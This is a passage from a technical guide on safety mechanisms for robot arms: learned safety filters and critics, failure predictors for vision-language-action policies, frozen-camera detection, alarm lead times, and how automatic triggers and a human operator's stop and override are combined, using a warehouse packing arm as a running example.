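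The guarantees of reachability theory do not apply to the learned version, because the world model, classifier and value function can all be wrong. The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) therefore treats such filters as empirical safeguards. In the Skittles test, the filter worked on bags of other colours but failed to prevent spills from two stiffer kinds of M&M's bag. With one of them, it began to intervene before the spill but could not prevent it. A filter on a packing arm may fail in the same way when the warehouse stocks a new type of carton.

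World models can also wrongly predict that a dangerous action is safe. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes a model whose training data never showed a robot entering the danger zone. When the model simulated the robot driving in, the predicted image jumped to one with the robot somewhere safe. A critic trained on such predictions would rate driving into the zone as harmless. This is a good reason to run a novelty estimate alongside a critic and to distrust a low risk score in an unfamiliar scene.

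### The critic needs the right inputs too

A critic trained on good labels can still miss a danger that its inputs do not reveal. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested this with a robot that held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. The labels for all the filters came from an infrared camera, but the filters differed in how else they used infrared.

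| Use of infrared beyond the labels | Trials in which the robot lifted the pan |
|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| As an input, in training and at run time | 100% |
| In training only, as a picture the model had to predict | 100% |

Each filter ran in 20 trials. The filter in the last row had only a colour camera at run time. It had learned that lifting the pan prevents overheating, but it could not determine when to lift it, so it intervened at widely varying temperatures and often too early.

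Ordinary accuracy can be high even when a classifier lacks an important input. Most of the wax examples were safe, and a classifier that used only the colour pictures labelled 87% of all the examples correctly. Its balanced accuracy was 63%, not much better than guessing. With infrared alone, balanced accuracy was 98%.

A missing sensor also makes a filter block safe actions. In a second test, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. A model with only a camera estimated the chance of a spill at below 20% for over half of the movements that caused one. A model with a touch sensor in the gripper made that mistake once in 50 trials. Kim and colleagues then adjusted each filter's threshold to let through about 12% of spills. Both filters let the robot pour from a full bottle in 14% of trials. With the empty bottle, where pouring was harmless, the filter with touch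 allowed it in 60% of trials and the camera-only filter in 18%.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) uses recorded runs to calculate the share of safe actions a filter must refuse. It groups similar pairs of latent states and actions into cells, and defines the "overlap" as the share of safe cases that lie in a cell with at least one hazard. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse the whole cell to block a hazard in it, so the overlap is the smallest share of safe actions it can refuse while blocking every recorded hazard. If 40 of 100 safe bulb grips share a cell with a grip that broke a bulb, such a filter must refuse at least 40% of safe grips. A trained critic can make finer distinctions than the cells do, but it cannot separate two cases with the same latent state and action.

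A large overlap can occur because the sensors don't capture the relevant information, in which case only a new sensor helps. It can also occur because the world model discarded that information, having been trained for prediction rather than safety. Mootz and colleagues compared three remedies for this second cause in a navigation task. A separate encoder, trained only on safety labels and placed beside the world model, produced the lowest overlap and the fewest refusals of safe actions.

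The packing arm's critic therefore has to receive the fingertip force and motor temperature while the robot works. Using them only to label the training data would repeat the wax experiment.

### The price of harm labels

Harm is rare in a working system, so a log of normal operation contains few examples of it. If the packing arm drops one transformer in 2,000 lifts, collecting 150 drops would take about 300,000 lifts. A critic that predicted every lift was safe would be right 99.95% of the time.

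Most teams therefore cause failures on purpose to collect training data. Nakamura and colleagues trained their world model on 1,300 runs: 1,000 random movements, 150 clean lifts and 150 lifts that spilled sweets. They labelled the failures by hand. Thananjeyan and colleagues steered their robots towards the nearest obstacle, or added noise near the blocks to make toppling likely. They used 20,000 recorded steps for the block task but found that 1,000 still gave good results.

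Deliberately causing harm to collect training data makes violations more common in the data than in ordinary work. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) built a set of 5,000 simulated runs, 88.6% of which contained a violation. This gives a model many failures to learn from, but its scores will not match the frequency of harm in a warehouse, so a team should set the trigger's threshold using data from ordinary work.

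Vision-language models can label pictures more cheaply than people. *ShieldVLA* (2026) describes a reachability critic whose targets came from such a model, which scored the robot's behaviour against a written list of criteria. When the critic guided the training of several VLAs, their safety cost fell by 57% on average across five benchmarks. This approach is promising for hazards that are visible on camera, such as a toppled box that a tired operator overlooks, but labels made from pictures cannot record grip force.

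A simulator can measure forces that no camera shows. *OopsieVerse* gives each simulated object a health score of 100. When the mechanical load on the object exceeds its limit, the object loses health at each time step in proportion to the excess:

damage = Λ · max(load − limit, 0).

A bulb with a limit of 10 and a rate Λ of 5 loses 10 points per step under a load of 12. Similar rules cover heat and spilled liquid. The same score can serve as a harm label for a critic, although the experiments used it to select training data and penalise damage.

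The benefit carried over to a real robot arm. Policies for shelving a cereal box and pouring water behaved unsafely in 75% of 20 real runs when their training data came from operators who had no damage display. When the researchers instead trained policies on a larger set of simulated recordings with the damaging episodes removed, 15% of runs were unsafe, and the policies completed about as many tasks. The method's weak point is that someone has to set the limit and the rate for each object by hand. If a bulb's limit were set to 20 in the simulator, the critic would learn to rate a crushing grip as safe.

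Safety rules written for testing can also serve as labels. The rules that Fan and colleagues added to simulated tasks return a graded margin, which measures how far a run stayed within a limit or exceeded it, and reachability requires a margin of this form.

Most critics also learn a single definition of harm, which is a problem when that definition changes. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user change the constraint at run time by supplying a picture of the situation to avoid. Tabbara and colleagues trained one critic that takes the constraint as a sentence. It reduced violations in simulated tasks but transferred only partly to constraints that were not in its training data. A warehouse that adds a new fragile product will probably need to collect new labels.

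The packing arm's team can get many of its labels without breaking goods. The arm can practice on a plastic bulb that is as stiff as a real one, survives every grip, and has a force sensor inside. The system can then label any force above 10 newtons as harm. Similarly, a dummy transformer can fall onto a foam mat hundreds of times.

The dummy transformer is the better investment. A critic that checks the arm 15 times a second leaves 67 milliseconds between checks, which is too long to save a bulb, so the fixed force limit has to protect the glass. A transformer gripped at one end takes about two seconds to twist free, which gives the critic time for about 30 checks.

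## Failure predictors for large robot policies

Training a safety critic for transformers takes hundreds of staged drops, and a VLA may do dozens of different jobs. Failure predictors, which assess an attempt while it is under way, need only labels that are easier to collect, showing whether each recorded attempt succeeded.

### Reading the policy's internal features

According to *SAFE* (2025), the internal features of a vision-language-action (VLA) model contain information about success and failure that carries over from one task to another. Its detector is a small network, trained on successful and failed runs, that reads these features at each step and outputs the likelihood that the attempt will fail.

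Each step gets its label from the outcome of the whole run, so correct steps in a failed run are mislabeled. If the packing arm grips, lifts and carries a transformer correctly, then drops it beside the box, even the good grip is labeled "failed". Marking the moment when each failure began would fix this, but someone would have to watch every recording.

Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, found a way to locate that moment from the outcome of the run alone. Their detector learns from two rules:

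1. The highest score in a failed run must exceed the highest score in a successful run by a margin m. The penalty for breaking this rule is max(0, m − highest failed score + highest successful score).
2. The largest jump in a failed run's score marks the start of the failure. The average score after the jump must exceed the average before it by a second margin.

Suppose the scores in the run with the dropped transformer are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.8, and the highest score in a successful run is 0.3. With m = 1, the first penalty is 1 − 0.9 + 0.3 = 0.4, so training raises the 0.9 and lowers the 0.3. The largest jump is from 0.2 to 0.7, so the failure starts at the fourth step. The average score rises from 0.13 before the jump to 0.8 after it, which is enough to avoid the second penalty.

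The estimated starting points were close to those that GPT-5.2 chose after watching the full videos. With OpenVLA, the estimates came 42% of the way through the run on average, compared with 40% for GPT-5.2's choices.

The table gives balanced accuracy for both detectors. In simulation, each detector was trained on 210 runs of seven tasks and tested on three new tasks. On the real robot, a UFactory xArm 6, each was trained on 72 runs of three tasks and tested on one new task.

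| Policy and test | *SAFE*, familiar tasks | *SAFE*, unseen tasks | Park and colleagues, familiar tasks | Park and colleagues, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated | 82.3% | 77.5% | 85.2% | 83.4% |
| π0, simulated | 87.0% | 80.1% | 88.5% | 89.2% |
| π0.5, simulated | 78.8% | 64.1% | 85.6% | 71.3% |
| π0.5, real cubes | 99.2% | 79.7% | 96.6% | 91.4% |
| π0.5, real kitchen items | 78.4% | 87.8% | 96.8% | 97.2% |

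These are strong results for a detector that adds about a millisecond per step. But Park and colleagues averaged them over thresholds designed to allow false alarms in 15%, 20% and 25% of successful runs. At those settings, a packing arm that completes 600 successful runs a day could stop unnecessarily 90 to 150 times a day.

The score can also help prevent failures. When Park and colleagues had π0 generate several actions at each step and executed the one with the lowest failure score, π0's success rate rose from 83.4% to 87.4%.

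### Measuring progress

Many failing robots simply stop getting anywhere. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, built a detector around this that needs no failed runs for training. They labelled each step t of a successful run of length T with the share of the run still to come, 1 − t/T. Then they fitted a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of π0.5's internal features, to estimate that share. The failure score is

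s = estimated share remaining − (1 − t/μ),

where μ is the average length of a successful run.

Suppose the arm takes 40 seconds on average to pack a transformer. After 20 seconds, half the run should remain. If the arm is still fumbling with the grip and the probe estimates that 0.8 of the run remains, the score is 0.3. The score keeps growing until the arm makes progress.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the probe on 600 simulated runs, half of which failed. They compared it with two versions of the detector from *SAFE* and with Robometer, a vision-language model that estimates progress from robot videos. The table shows the share of failures each method had caught by a given point in the run, with false alarms held to 5%.

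| Detector | 25% of run | 50% of run | 75% of run | End of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 0% | 19% | 54% | 64% |
| *SAFE*, simple network | 0% | 8% | 41% | 77% |
| *SAFE*, network with memory | 11% | 37% | 59% | 72% |
| Robometer, as released | 1% | 8% | 21% | 33% |
| Robometer, after further training | 0% | 34% | 62% | 72% |

Some failures begin late, so a low early detection rate does not always mean the detector is slow. But the probe can react only after the robot falls behind schedule.

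On a real Franka arm, Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how well the probe's score separated failing moments from normal ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The probe reached 0.87 for stacking blocks and 0.92 for moving an open bag of sweets, but only 0.26 for pouring coffee beans without spilling. A second version, which had not trained on pouring, reached 0.84 on it. With only ten failed runs per task, neither pouring result is reliable. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that spilled beans fill too little of the picture to change the policy's features much. A cracked bulb would be at least as hard to detect.

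The score also does not rise when a robot is ahead of schedule. If the packing arm swings a transformer dangerously fast, its failure score goes down.

An alternative is to ask a vision-language model whether the robot is making progress on its task. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) introduced this approach in a system called Sentinel, which runs two detectors in parallel. STAC, the plan-comparison score described earlier, checks for erratic behaviour, while the vision-language model checks whether the robot has stalled or drifted off course. Agia reports that neither detector needs examples of failure.

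The video model's weakness is its speed. When Park and colleagues had an eight-billion-parameter model judge each frame of OpenVLA's runs, it took 2.3 seconds per judgement and reached 71.2% balanced accuracy, compared with 84.3% for their own detector. A transformer held at one end twists free in about 2 seconds, so the judgement would come after the robot had dropped the transformer. Video models are better suited to problems that develop slowly, such as an arm nudging the same box for half a minute.

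### Imagining the result of a planned action

A world model can reveal a bad plan before the robot executes it, even when the scene still looks normal. The latent safety filter uses a world model to check the next action, whereas the three detectors below use one to check a whole stretch of planned movement.

*Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is designed for long tasks. The system uses recent camera images and the policy's planned actions to predict the features of future images. A second network takes all the predictions so far and outputs a failure score. It needs this history because the same image can mean different things at different stages. For example, a toy on the table is normal before the robot grasps it but a bad sign after the robot has lifted it. On real robots, a version without the history did little better than guessing.

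Balanced accuracy in simulation was 94% for tasks averaging 253 steps, 80% for tasks averaging 1,484 steps and 78% for household jobs averaging 8,557 steps. Zhang and colleagues chose the false-alarm setting that gave the best balanced accuracy in cross-validation, so a builder can expect somewhat lower accuracy. On a ReactorX-200 arm and a Franka arm, the score's ability to separate failed from successful runs measured 0.79 to 0.93, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. These figures cover whole runs, so they don't show how early the alarms came.

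*ContactGuard* (2026) describes a check for the moment just before a grasp:

1. An encoder turns the camera views into a short list of features.
2. A world model predicts how the features will change as the robot carries out its planned actions, up to a point after contact.
3. A small classifier estimates from the predicted features whether the grasp will fail.
4. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the robot aborts before it touches anything.

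The world model learns from unlabelled recordings, which are easy to collect, and only the small classifier needs labelled grasps. The system has aborted bad grasps live on a real robot. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) cites a time of 19 milliseconds for the whole check, compared with 184 milliseconds for Foresight, on different hardware.

Liu and colleagues combined a detector, which scores the current picture, with a more complex predictor, which scores the picture that a world model forecasts after the next planned actions. An alarm sounds if either score is too high. The table gives the counts from one test on simulated tabletop tasks.

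| What raised an alarm | OpenVLA: 75 failed runs | OpenVLA: 75 successful runs | π0: 60 failed runs | π0: 90 successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 41 | 6 | 38 | 1 |
| Predictor only | 17 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Detector only | 4 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Neither | 13 | 54 | 9 | 87 |

Together, the predictor and the detector caught 83% of OpenVLA's failures and 85% of π0's. With OpenVLA, the predictor alone raised false alarms in 17% of successful runs and the detector alone in 19%, but using both raised false alarms in 28%. A team that combines several triggers should therefore set each threshold based on the combined false-alarm rate.

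The predictor uses the planned actions. When Liu and colleagues replaced them with actions from another run of the same task, its balanced accuracy on OpenVLA fell from 76% to 67%.

The researchers also ran the system on a pair of AgileX PIPER arms, with 40 test runs per task. Balanced accuracy was 71% for folding cloth, 90% for stacking plates and 80% for picking cubes. The system logged alarms without stopping the arms, so the researchers could see how each run ended and tell which alarms were false.

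### When the camera picture is wrong

All of these detectors trust the camera. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ActFovea*, built a safeguard that checks whether the pictures agree with the robot's own joint readings. It needs no training:

1. From the joint angles and recent actions, it calculates where the gripper should appear in each picture and how it should move.
2. It compares this with the position and motion visible in the picture.
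3. It combines any disagreement with the age of the picture and its similarity to earlier ones into a risk score.
4. If the fault looks repairable, it corrects the picture or shortens the next movement. If the same old picture keeps arriving, it stops the arm and repeats the gripper's last command, so the arm keeps hold of its load.

In one test, the cameras froze partway through 2,000 simulated runs controlled by π0. Without the safeguard, the policy kept acting on the old picture and failed in 97% of runs. With it, every run ended in a timely stop. The arm took an average of 2 more actions after the detection, compared with 259 when the researchers disabled the stop. The safeguard did not reduce success when nothing was wrong (93.8% with it, 93.0% without). The simulation counted failed tasks, not collisions.

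An operator could easily miss a frozen camera picture, because it looks as if the robot arm has paused, and policies often pause. If the operator and the policy rely on the same two cameras, both stop getting current pictures at the same moment while the arm keeps moving. A frozen picture therefore belongs on the packing arm's hazard list. A trigger can detect it from the picture timestamps and joint angles, but may have only half a second to act if the arm is already swinging a transformer towards a post.

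A simple check of picture age covers part of this hazard. Yu and colleagues tested a rule that held the arm still whenever pictures were old or repeated. After a freeze, it held the arm at 97% of decisions, but they count those runs as unprotected because the rule never ended them. When the pictures were three frames late, the rule held the arm still the whole time, and the success rate fell to zero. A packing arm's rule should tolerate the normal video delay, and it also needs the comparison with joint motion in case a faulty camera puts new timestamps on old pictures.

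### How early the alarm comes

By most published measures, a predictor has caught a failure even if its alarm sounds only as a dropped object hits the floor, because balanced accuracy counts an alarm at any point in the run. Some studies therefore also report when the alarm came relative to the start of the failure, which they define as the first irreversible mistake or the point where the robot has clearly strayed from the task.

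Liu and colleagues measured this for π0, using a vision-language model to mark the start of each failure. The table compares four detectors, including Diff-DAgger, an uncertainty score for generative policies. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the balanced accuracy and the number of failures caught.

| Detector | Failures caught | False alarms | Average time of alarm, as a share of the run |
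|---|---|---|---|
| Diff-DAgger | 99% | 93% | 12.0% before the failure began |
| Liu and colleagues | 78% | 5% | 4.5% before |
| *SAFE*, simple network | 84% | 11% | 1.9% after |
| FIPER | 85% | 12% | 17.7% after |

Diff-DAgger appears to give the best warning, but it raises an alarm in nearly every run, so many of its early warnings are luck. Time-weighted accuracy, another common measure, also rewards lucky early alarms. It scores a caught failure as 1 − t/T, where t is the time of the alarm and T is the length of the run. If trouble starts 16 seconds into a 20-second run, a well-founded alarm at 15 seconds scores 0.25, while a random one at 2 seconds scores 0.9.

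The choice of training labels also affects how early the alarm comes. Liu and colleagues trained the simple network from *SAFE* in two ways. When they labeled every step of a failed run "failed", balanced accuracy was 80%, but the average alarm came 93% of the way through the run, counting a missed failure as 100%. When they raised the label gradually from 0 to 1 over the run, balanced accuracy fell to 69%, but the average alarm came at 64%.

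For a hazard, the useful measure is the lead time in seconds:

lead time = time of harm − time of alarm.

The alarm is in time only if the lead is longer than the response takes. Suppose a team stages five drops of a dummy transformer and gets leads of 3.1, 2.2, 1.4, 0.6 and −0.3 seconds, an average of 1.4 seconds. An automatic response that takes 0.5 seconds would be in time for four of the drops. A surprised operator who needs 1.6 seconds to send a stop would be in time for two, and one who needs 3 seconds to take control would be in time for one. The team should report these counts instead of the average.

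An alarm that sounds after a failure has started can still be useful if there is time to act before the harm occurs. If a robot makes the mistake of gripping a transformer at one end, the harm comes seconds later, when the transformer falls. With a bulb, the harm comes only 0.05 seconds after the mistake.

### Unseen tasks and new policies

In these studies, an "unseen" task is usually one the detector has not trained on, though the policy often has. Park and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on demonstrations of all eight of their real tasks, then held some of those tasks back from the detector's training. A new product in the warehouse would be new to the policy as well, so the policy's internal features may be less informative than they were in these tests.

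Detectors that read internal features still work better on new tasks than novelty estimates do. In simulated tests by Bhardwaj and colleagues, the progress probe's score for separating failed from successful runs was 0.91 on familiar tasks and 0.90 on unseen ones, while the score for the novelty estimate logpZO fell from 0.90 to 0.63. A novelty estimate treats a new task as unusual even when the robot is doing well, but the progress probe detects when a run is late, which means much the same thing in any task.

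Liu and colleagues found transfer harder. On three unseen tasks, their combined system had a balanced accuracy of 68%, even though they set its thresholds on successful runs of those same tasks. They measured 65% for the detector from *SAFE*, while Park and colleagues measured 77.5% on the same policy and set of tasks. The two teams used different training labels and thresholds, so a builder can't reliably compare accuracy figures from different papers.

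A detector can also become less accurate when the policy changes. Zhang and colleagues trained one on runs of ACT, a smaller policy, and tested it on π0.5. It scored 0.56, close to guessing, while a detector trained on π0.5 and tested on ACT scored 0.94. They think the detector trained only on ACT classifies π0.5's recoveries from mistakes as failures. For example, π0.5 may miss the first toy, pick up the second, and then return for the first. A policy that learns from takeovers should also get better at recovering, so the team should retest the detector after each round of training.

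### Why most predictors miss harm

The labels on the training runs record only whether the robot completed its task, so detectors trained on them, like ThriftyDAgger's critic, count a cracked bulb that reaches its box as a success. The progress probe has the same bias because it learns what a completed task looks like.

Labeling training runs "damaged" or "undamaged", instead of failed or successful, would help with some hazards. The method of Park and colleagues is promising here because teams often discover damage only afterwards. If an inspector finds a dented transformer, the team knows that the run caused harm but not when. The detector could look for the moment of damage from those labels alone. For bulbs, the team would also have to add fingertip force to the detector's inputs.

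The table shows where a predictor could help the packing arm.

| Hazard | Most useful predictor | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer held at one end twists out of the gripper | A check before contact, as in *ContactGuard* | Labelled examples of grips at one end |
| Loose packing strap catches on the gripper | A predictor that imagines the lift, as in *Foresight* | Recorded lifts with caught straps |
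| Stack of boxes leans into the arm's path | A detector that judges the current picture, as in *ReAP* | Recorded runs with leaning stacks, and a camera that covers them |
| Camera picture freezes while the arm moves | A comparison of pictures with joint readings, as in *ActFovea* | Joint angles and calibrated cameras |

The check before contact is the best place to start. If the arm aborts before closing its gripper, it has nothing to drop, and a false alarm requires only a second attempt. The same system could run again before the lift.

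Failure predictors add little for the other hazards on the list. Their inputs don't include grip force, motor heat or contact outside the camera images, and simple sensors measure all three directly. Joint limits and fixed posts are easier to handle with a calculation from the joint angles. The arm has 0.3 seconds to respond when the worker reaches into the box, and a predictor that misses one failure in six can't replace a light curtain there.

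## Joining the triggers to the human gate

No single trigger covers every hazard on the packing arm's list, so the arm needs several triggers as well as its operator. In a combined gate, either the operator or a trigger can start an intervention. That rule doesn't specify what the arm should do when the two conflict, for example when the operator wants to continue a lift that a trigger has stopped.

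### Who has the last word

A command to stop should beat a command to move, whatever its source. The operator can then always stop the arm, and no trigger can cancel that stop. For movement, fixed limits outrank the operator, and the operator outranks the policy. In the notation of the human gate, with h = 1 while the operator has control and h = 0 otherwise, the arm executes

F(h · π_H(x) + (1 − h) · π_N(o)).

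The function F passes on any command that stays within the fixed limits and replaces any other command with a stop. F also checks the operator's commands, so the force limit for the bulb still applies when an operator without touch feedback squeezes too hard during a takeover.

*A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) collects 361 requirements from standards, regulations and research. It describes human override as the last layer of control when automatic safeguards fail. Yet one of the requirements lets operators change a robot's settings only within its safety limits. The two are compatible if an override can always stop the arm but can move it only within the fixed limits.

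The operator can be allowed to override other automatic stops, provided they can check whether the alarm is right. An operator can see from the video that a carton with new print is harmless, but can't judge a force reading from it.

| What stopped the arm | Can the remote operator override it? | Condition for continuing |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain or laser scanner | No | The worker leaves and someone on site restarts the arm |
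| Force limit that protects people | No | Someone on site checks the point of contact |
| Frozen camera picture | No | Live pictures return |
| Joint or temperature limit | Only to move away from the limit or put the load down | The reading returns to normal |
| Bulb's grip limit | Only to loosen the grip | The grip force returns to normal |
| Safety critic or failure predictor | Yes, at reduced speed | The operator sees which outcome the model predicts |
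| Novelty estimate | Yes | The operator compares the picture with a normal one |

A stop must not keep a person pinned, so people on site also need a way to release the brakes or back the arm off by hand.

One requirement that Mavridou and colleagues took from ISO standards is that autonomous operation resumes after a detected failure only when someone deliberately restarts it from outside the shared workspace. A remote operator is always outside the workspace but can't see all of it, so some restarts in the table are left to people on site. According to the component maker IDEC, the 2025 revision of ISO 10218-2 has a clause on local control, remote control and a single point of control. Anyone should be able to stop the packing arm, but only one person at a time should be able to start it.

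### Matching the response to the time available

In the analysis by Mavridou and colleagues, the robot detects a failure, a person typically chooses the response, and both carry it out. That division works only if the person has enough time and information. Otherwise the controller has to choose the response itself, from five main options:

- **Warn:** the policy continues and the operator receives an alarm.
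- **Slow:** the arm continues at reduced speed, which gives the operator more time.
- **Hold and ask:** the arm stands still, keeps its grip and waits for an answer.
- **Retreat:** the arm backs away from whatever it is pressing on.
- **Stop:** the arm stands still until someone deliberately restarts it.

The 2025 standard for industrial robots also separates kinds of stop. iTeh Standards' *Robotics — Safety requirements* lists emergency, protective and normal stops. The machine-safety firm IBF Solutions explains that a normal stop should not release the load unintentionally, and that its purpose is partly to reduce misuse of the emergency stop. Hold and ask is closest to a normal stop. (A humanoid may have to sit down instead.)

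The operator needs up to 1.6 seconds to send a stop and 3 to 10 seconds to take control, which suggests the following divisions.

| Time before harm | Operator can check the alarm | Operator cannot check the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 seconds | Respond automatically, then inform the operator | Respond automatically, then inform the operator |
| 2 to 10 seconds | Slow and warn | Hold and ask, showing the sensor reading |
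| Over 10 seconds | Warn | Warn and recommend an action; hold if nobody answers |

Some triggers call for help with the task and need no emergency response. *Reward-DAgger* (2026), for example, requests a human takeover based on a model's estimates of task progress, including when the robot suddenly undoes earlier progress. If the packing arm mistakenly puts a bulb back in its tray, it can wait for the operator.

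Retreating can also put people at risk. *ARMADA* (2025) describes a robot that returns to an earlier point in its run while people restore the scene, for instance after it tips over a cup of marbles. In a warehouse, someone may have entered the space the arm passed through earlier, so the arm should retreat only where its scanner shows no one.

### Handing control to the operator

A trigger may stop an arm while its operator is busy with another arm. *ARMADA* queues requests for help and gives the earliest one to the next free operator. That order is reasonable for failed tasks, but for hazards, the request with the least time left before harm should go first.

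Waiting for the operator can also create a hazard. While the arm holds a transformer at full stretch, its shoulder motor keeps heating up. After perhaps 30 seconds without an answer, the arm should lower the load onto a surface it has already checked.

A handover can then run as follows:

1. The trigger stops the arm, and the controller deletes the rest of the policy's plan.
2. The operator's screen shows the cause of the stop and what the arm is holding.
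3. The control device moves to match the arm's pose, so the arm doesn't jump when the operator takes over.
4. The operator takes control, with the fixed limits still active.
5. When the return conditions hold, the operator presses a button, and the policy makes a new plan from the arm's current position.

Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026), in *I3L*, built a control device that performs several of these steps. Its motorised arms follow the policy's commands, and touching a grip transfers control to the operator. On a single Franka arm, the controller deletes old plans at takeover and at release, then holds the arm still until the policy makes a new one.

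On a larger two-armed robot, their system shifts gradually from the policy's command to the operator's over two seconds. The takeover is smooth, but after one second the policy still supplies half the command, and a sliding transformer would already have fallen. If the packing arm stops before the handover, the controller can give the operator full control immediately.

For an invisible danger, an alarm such as "Grip 9 N, bulb limit 8 N" is much more useful than "anomaly detected", and the screen should offer a suitable action, such as loosening the grip. Touch can carry some of this information. *Haptic Shared Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) describes a system that lets the operator feel how deep a needle has gone. The requirements that Mavridou and colleagues collected include a US federal rule that warnings must reach people through at least two senses. A sound or vibration would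 also reach an operator who is looking at another screen.

### Stricter conditions for returning control

Cai and colleagues point out that ending an intervention is a separate problem from starting one. If the same threshold does both, a score that hovers around it will switch control back and forth. With a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.51, 0.49, 0.52 and 0.48 would cause four switches. If the robot called the operator above 0.5 but took back control only below 0.3, the same scores would cause only one.

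ThriftyDAgger uses such a gap between calling the operator and returning control to the robot. In their experiments, Hoque and colleagues set the thresholds for calling the operator at about the top 1% of past scores. The robot resumes only if its risk is below the median of past scores and its proposed action is close to the operator's.

Agreement with the operator is poor evidence of safety when the operator lacks information. The policy's action would match the operator's if both would crush the bulb, but the policy would be kept from resuming if it alone proposed a gentle grip. The packing arm's policy should therefore resume only after the score that caused the stop has stayed below a lower threshold for a couple of seconds and the operator has confirmed that the task can continue.

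The confirmation should be deliberate. In the car that Kelly and colleagues tested, the driver took control by turning the wheel and returned it by pressing a button. With Ai and colleagues' device, letting go of the grip returns control to the policy after 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. If the touch sensor disconnects and no other control is active, the system also treats this as letting go. That is convenient for household tasks, but on the packing arm a broken cable should lead to a hold.

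### The objection to automatic switching

Kelly and colleagues rejected automatic requests for help because frequent switching makes people steer worse. They cite pilots who overcorrect when they sense a control system limiting their authority. They also note that switching between two controllers can make a system unstable even if each controller is stable alone.

The handover above avoids most of this problem. A learned trigger can stop the arm, but it never starts a takeover in mid-movement or takes control back from the operator. This requires a job that can be paused, as packing usually can and driving in traffic often can't. *LazyDAgger* (2021) states the same assumption for its own method.

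Hoque and colleagues give a formula for the burden on the operator:

B = C · (L + I),

where C is the number of interventions, L the time lost in switching to the operator and back, and I the time spent steering in each one. Suppose each pair of switches takes 4 seconds. Six interventions of 5 seconds cost 6 × (4 + 5) = 54 seconds, while two of 15 seconds cost 38, although the operator steers for 30 seconds either way.

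Their three-robot study suggests that frequent interruptions cause trouble. SafeDAgger, which calls for help when it predicts that the robot's action will differ from the expert's, averaged 22.1 interventions and 3.0 completed tasks. ThriftyDAgger averaged 7.9 interventions and 9.2 completed tasks. The methods also differ in when they ask for help, so the number of interventions may not explain the whole gap in completed tasks.

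*BlenDAgger* blends the person's corrections with the policy's actions instead of switching between them. This may feel smoother, but the policy still has some influence over the arm, so blending can't replace a stop.

Part of the objection still applies to fixed limits during a takeover. When the grip limit stops the fingers, the operator may think the controls are lagging and squeeze harder. The control device should vibrate to show that a limit is active. The controller should also discard the extra squeeze, or the fingers may snap shut when the limit no longer applies.

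### How much a trigger adds to the operator

The value of a combined gate depends on how much the operator's misses overlap with the trigger's. Suppose the operator misses a share p = 40% of hazards and a trigger misses q = 20%. If the misses are independent, both miss 0.4 × 0.2 = 8%. If they have a correlation ρ, the share that both miss is

pq + ρ · √(p(1 − p) · q(1 − q)).

With ρ = 0.5, this gives 0.08 + 0.5 × √(0.24 × 0.16) = 0.178, or about 18%. The conditional catch rate is then 1 − 0.178/0.4, or about 56%.

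| Correlation of misses | Hazards that both miss | Conditional catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| −0.41 (lowest possible) | 0% | 100% |
| 0 | 8% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 56% |
| 0.61 (highest possible) | 20% | 50% |

The trigger catches 80% of all hazards in every row. A less accurate trigger can be the better choice if it uses a different sensor. A trigger that misses 30% of hazards independently of the operator leaves 12% uncaught, compared with 18% for the 80% trigger when its misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the operator's.

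Correlations of this size occur between automatic triggers. In the OpenVLA test by Liu and colleagues, the predictor missed 17 of 75 failures and the detector missed 30. Both missed the same failure in 13 runs, compared with about 7 expected if their misses were independent, which is a correlation of 0.4. Both triggers relied on camera images. A camera-based trigger and an operator watching the same video may also tend to miss the same failures.

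### How false alarms add up

If each of five triggers raises a false alarm in 2% of episodes, independently of the others, the share of episodes with at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6%.

On a packing arm that completes 600 successful runs a day, that is about 58 interruptions, compared with 12 for a single trigger. To keep the total at 2%, each of the five triggers would have to stay at about 0.4%. Too many alarms may also lead operators to dismiss real ones.

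Two triggers have a lower combined false alarm rate when their false alarms tend to coincide. In the same OpenVLA test, the combined rate was 28%, compared with the 33% expected if the two triggers' false alarms were independent.

It is better to let each trigger act alone and give the less reliable ones milder responses, such as slowing the arm. The team can then set each trigger's threshold according to how much its response disrupts the task. With five independent triggers, requiring two to agree before the arm stops would reduce false alarms to 0.4% of episodes, but it would leave the bulb unprotected because only the fingertip sensor detects a crushing grip.

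### A coverage matrix for the packing arm

A coverage matrix shows which trigger should catch each hazard and which could serve as a backup. In this matrix, "sensor limits" include force, temperature and presence sensors, as well as simple calculations from joint angles and the age of a picture.

| Hazard | Operator | Sensor limits | Novelty estimate | Safety critic | Failure predictor | Automatic response |
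|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper crushes a bulb | – | Main | – | – | – | Stop closing, open slightly |
| Transformer slides in a weak grip | – | Main | – | Backup | – | Tighten grip, lower load |
| Shoulder motor overheats | – | Main | – | – | – | Warn, then lower load |
| Elbow reaches its limit | – | Main | – | – | – | Slow, then stop |
| Forearm crushes a hidden carton | – | Main | – | – | – | Stop and retreat |
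| Transformer swings into a post | – | Main | – | Backup | – | Brake, keep hold |
| Transformer held at one end twists free | Sometimes | Backup, but late | – | Main | Backup | Hold before the lift and ask |
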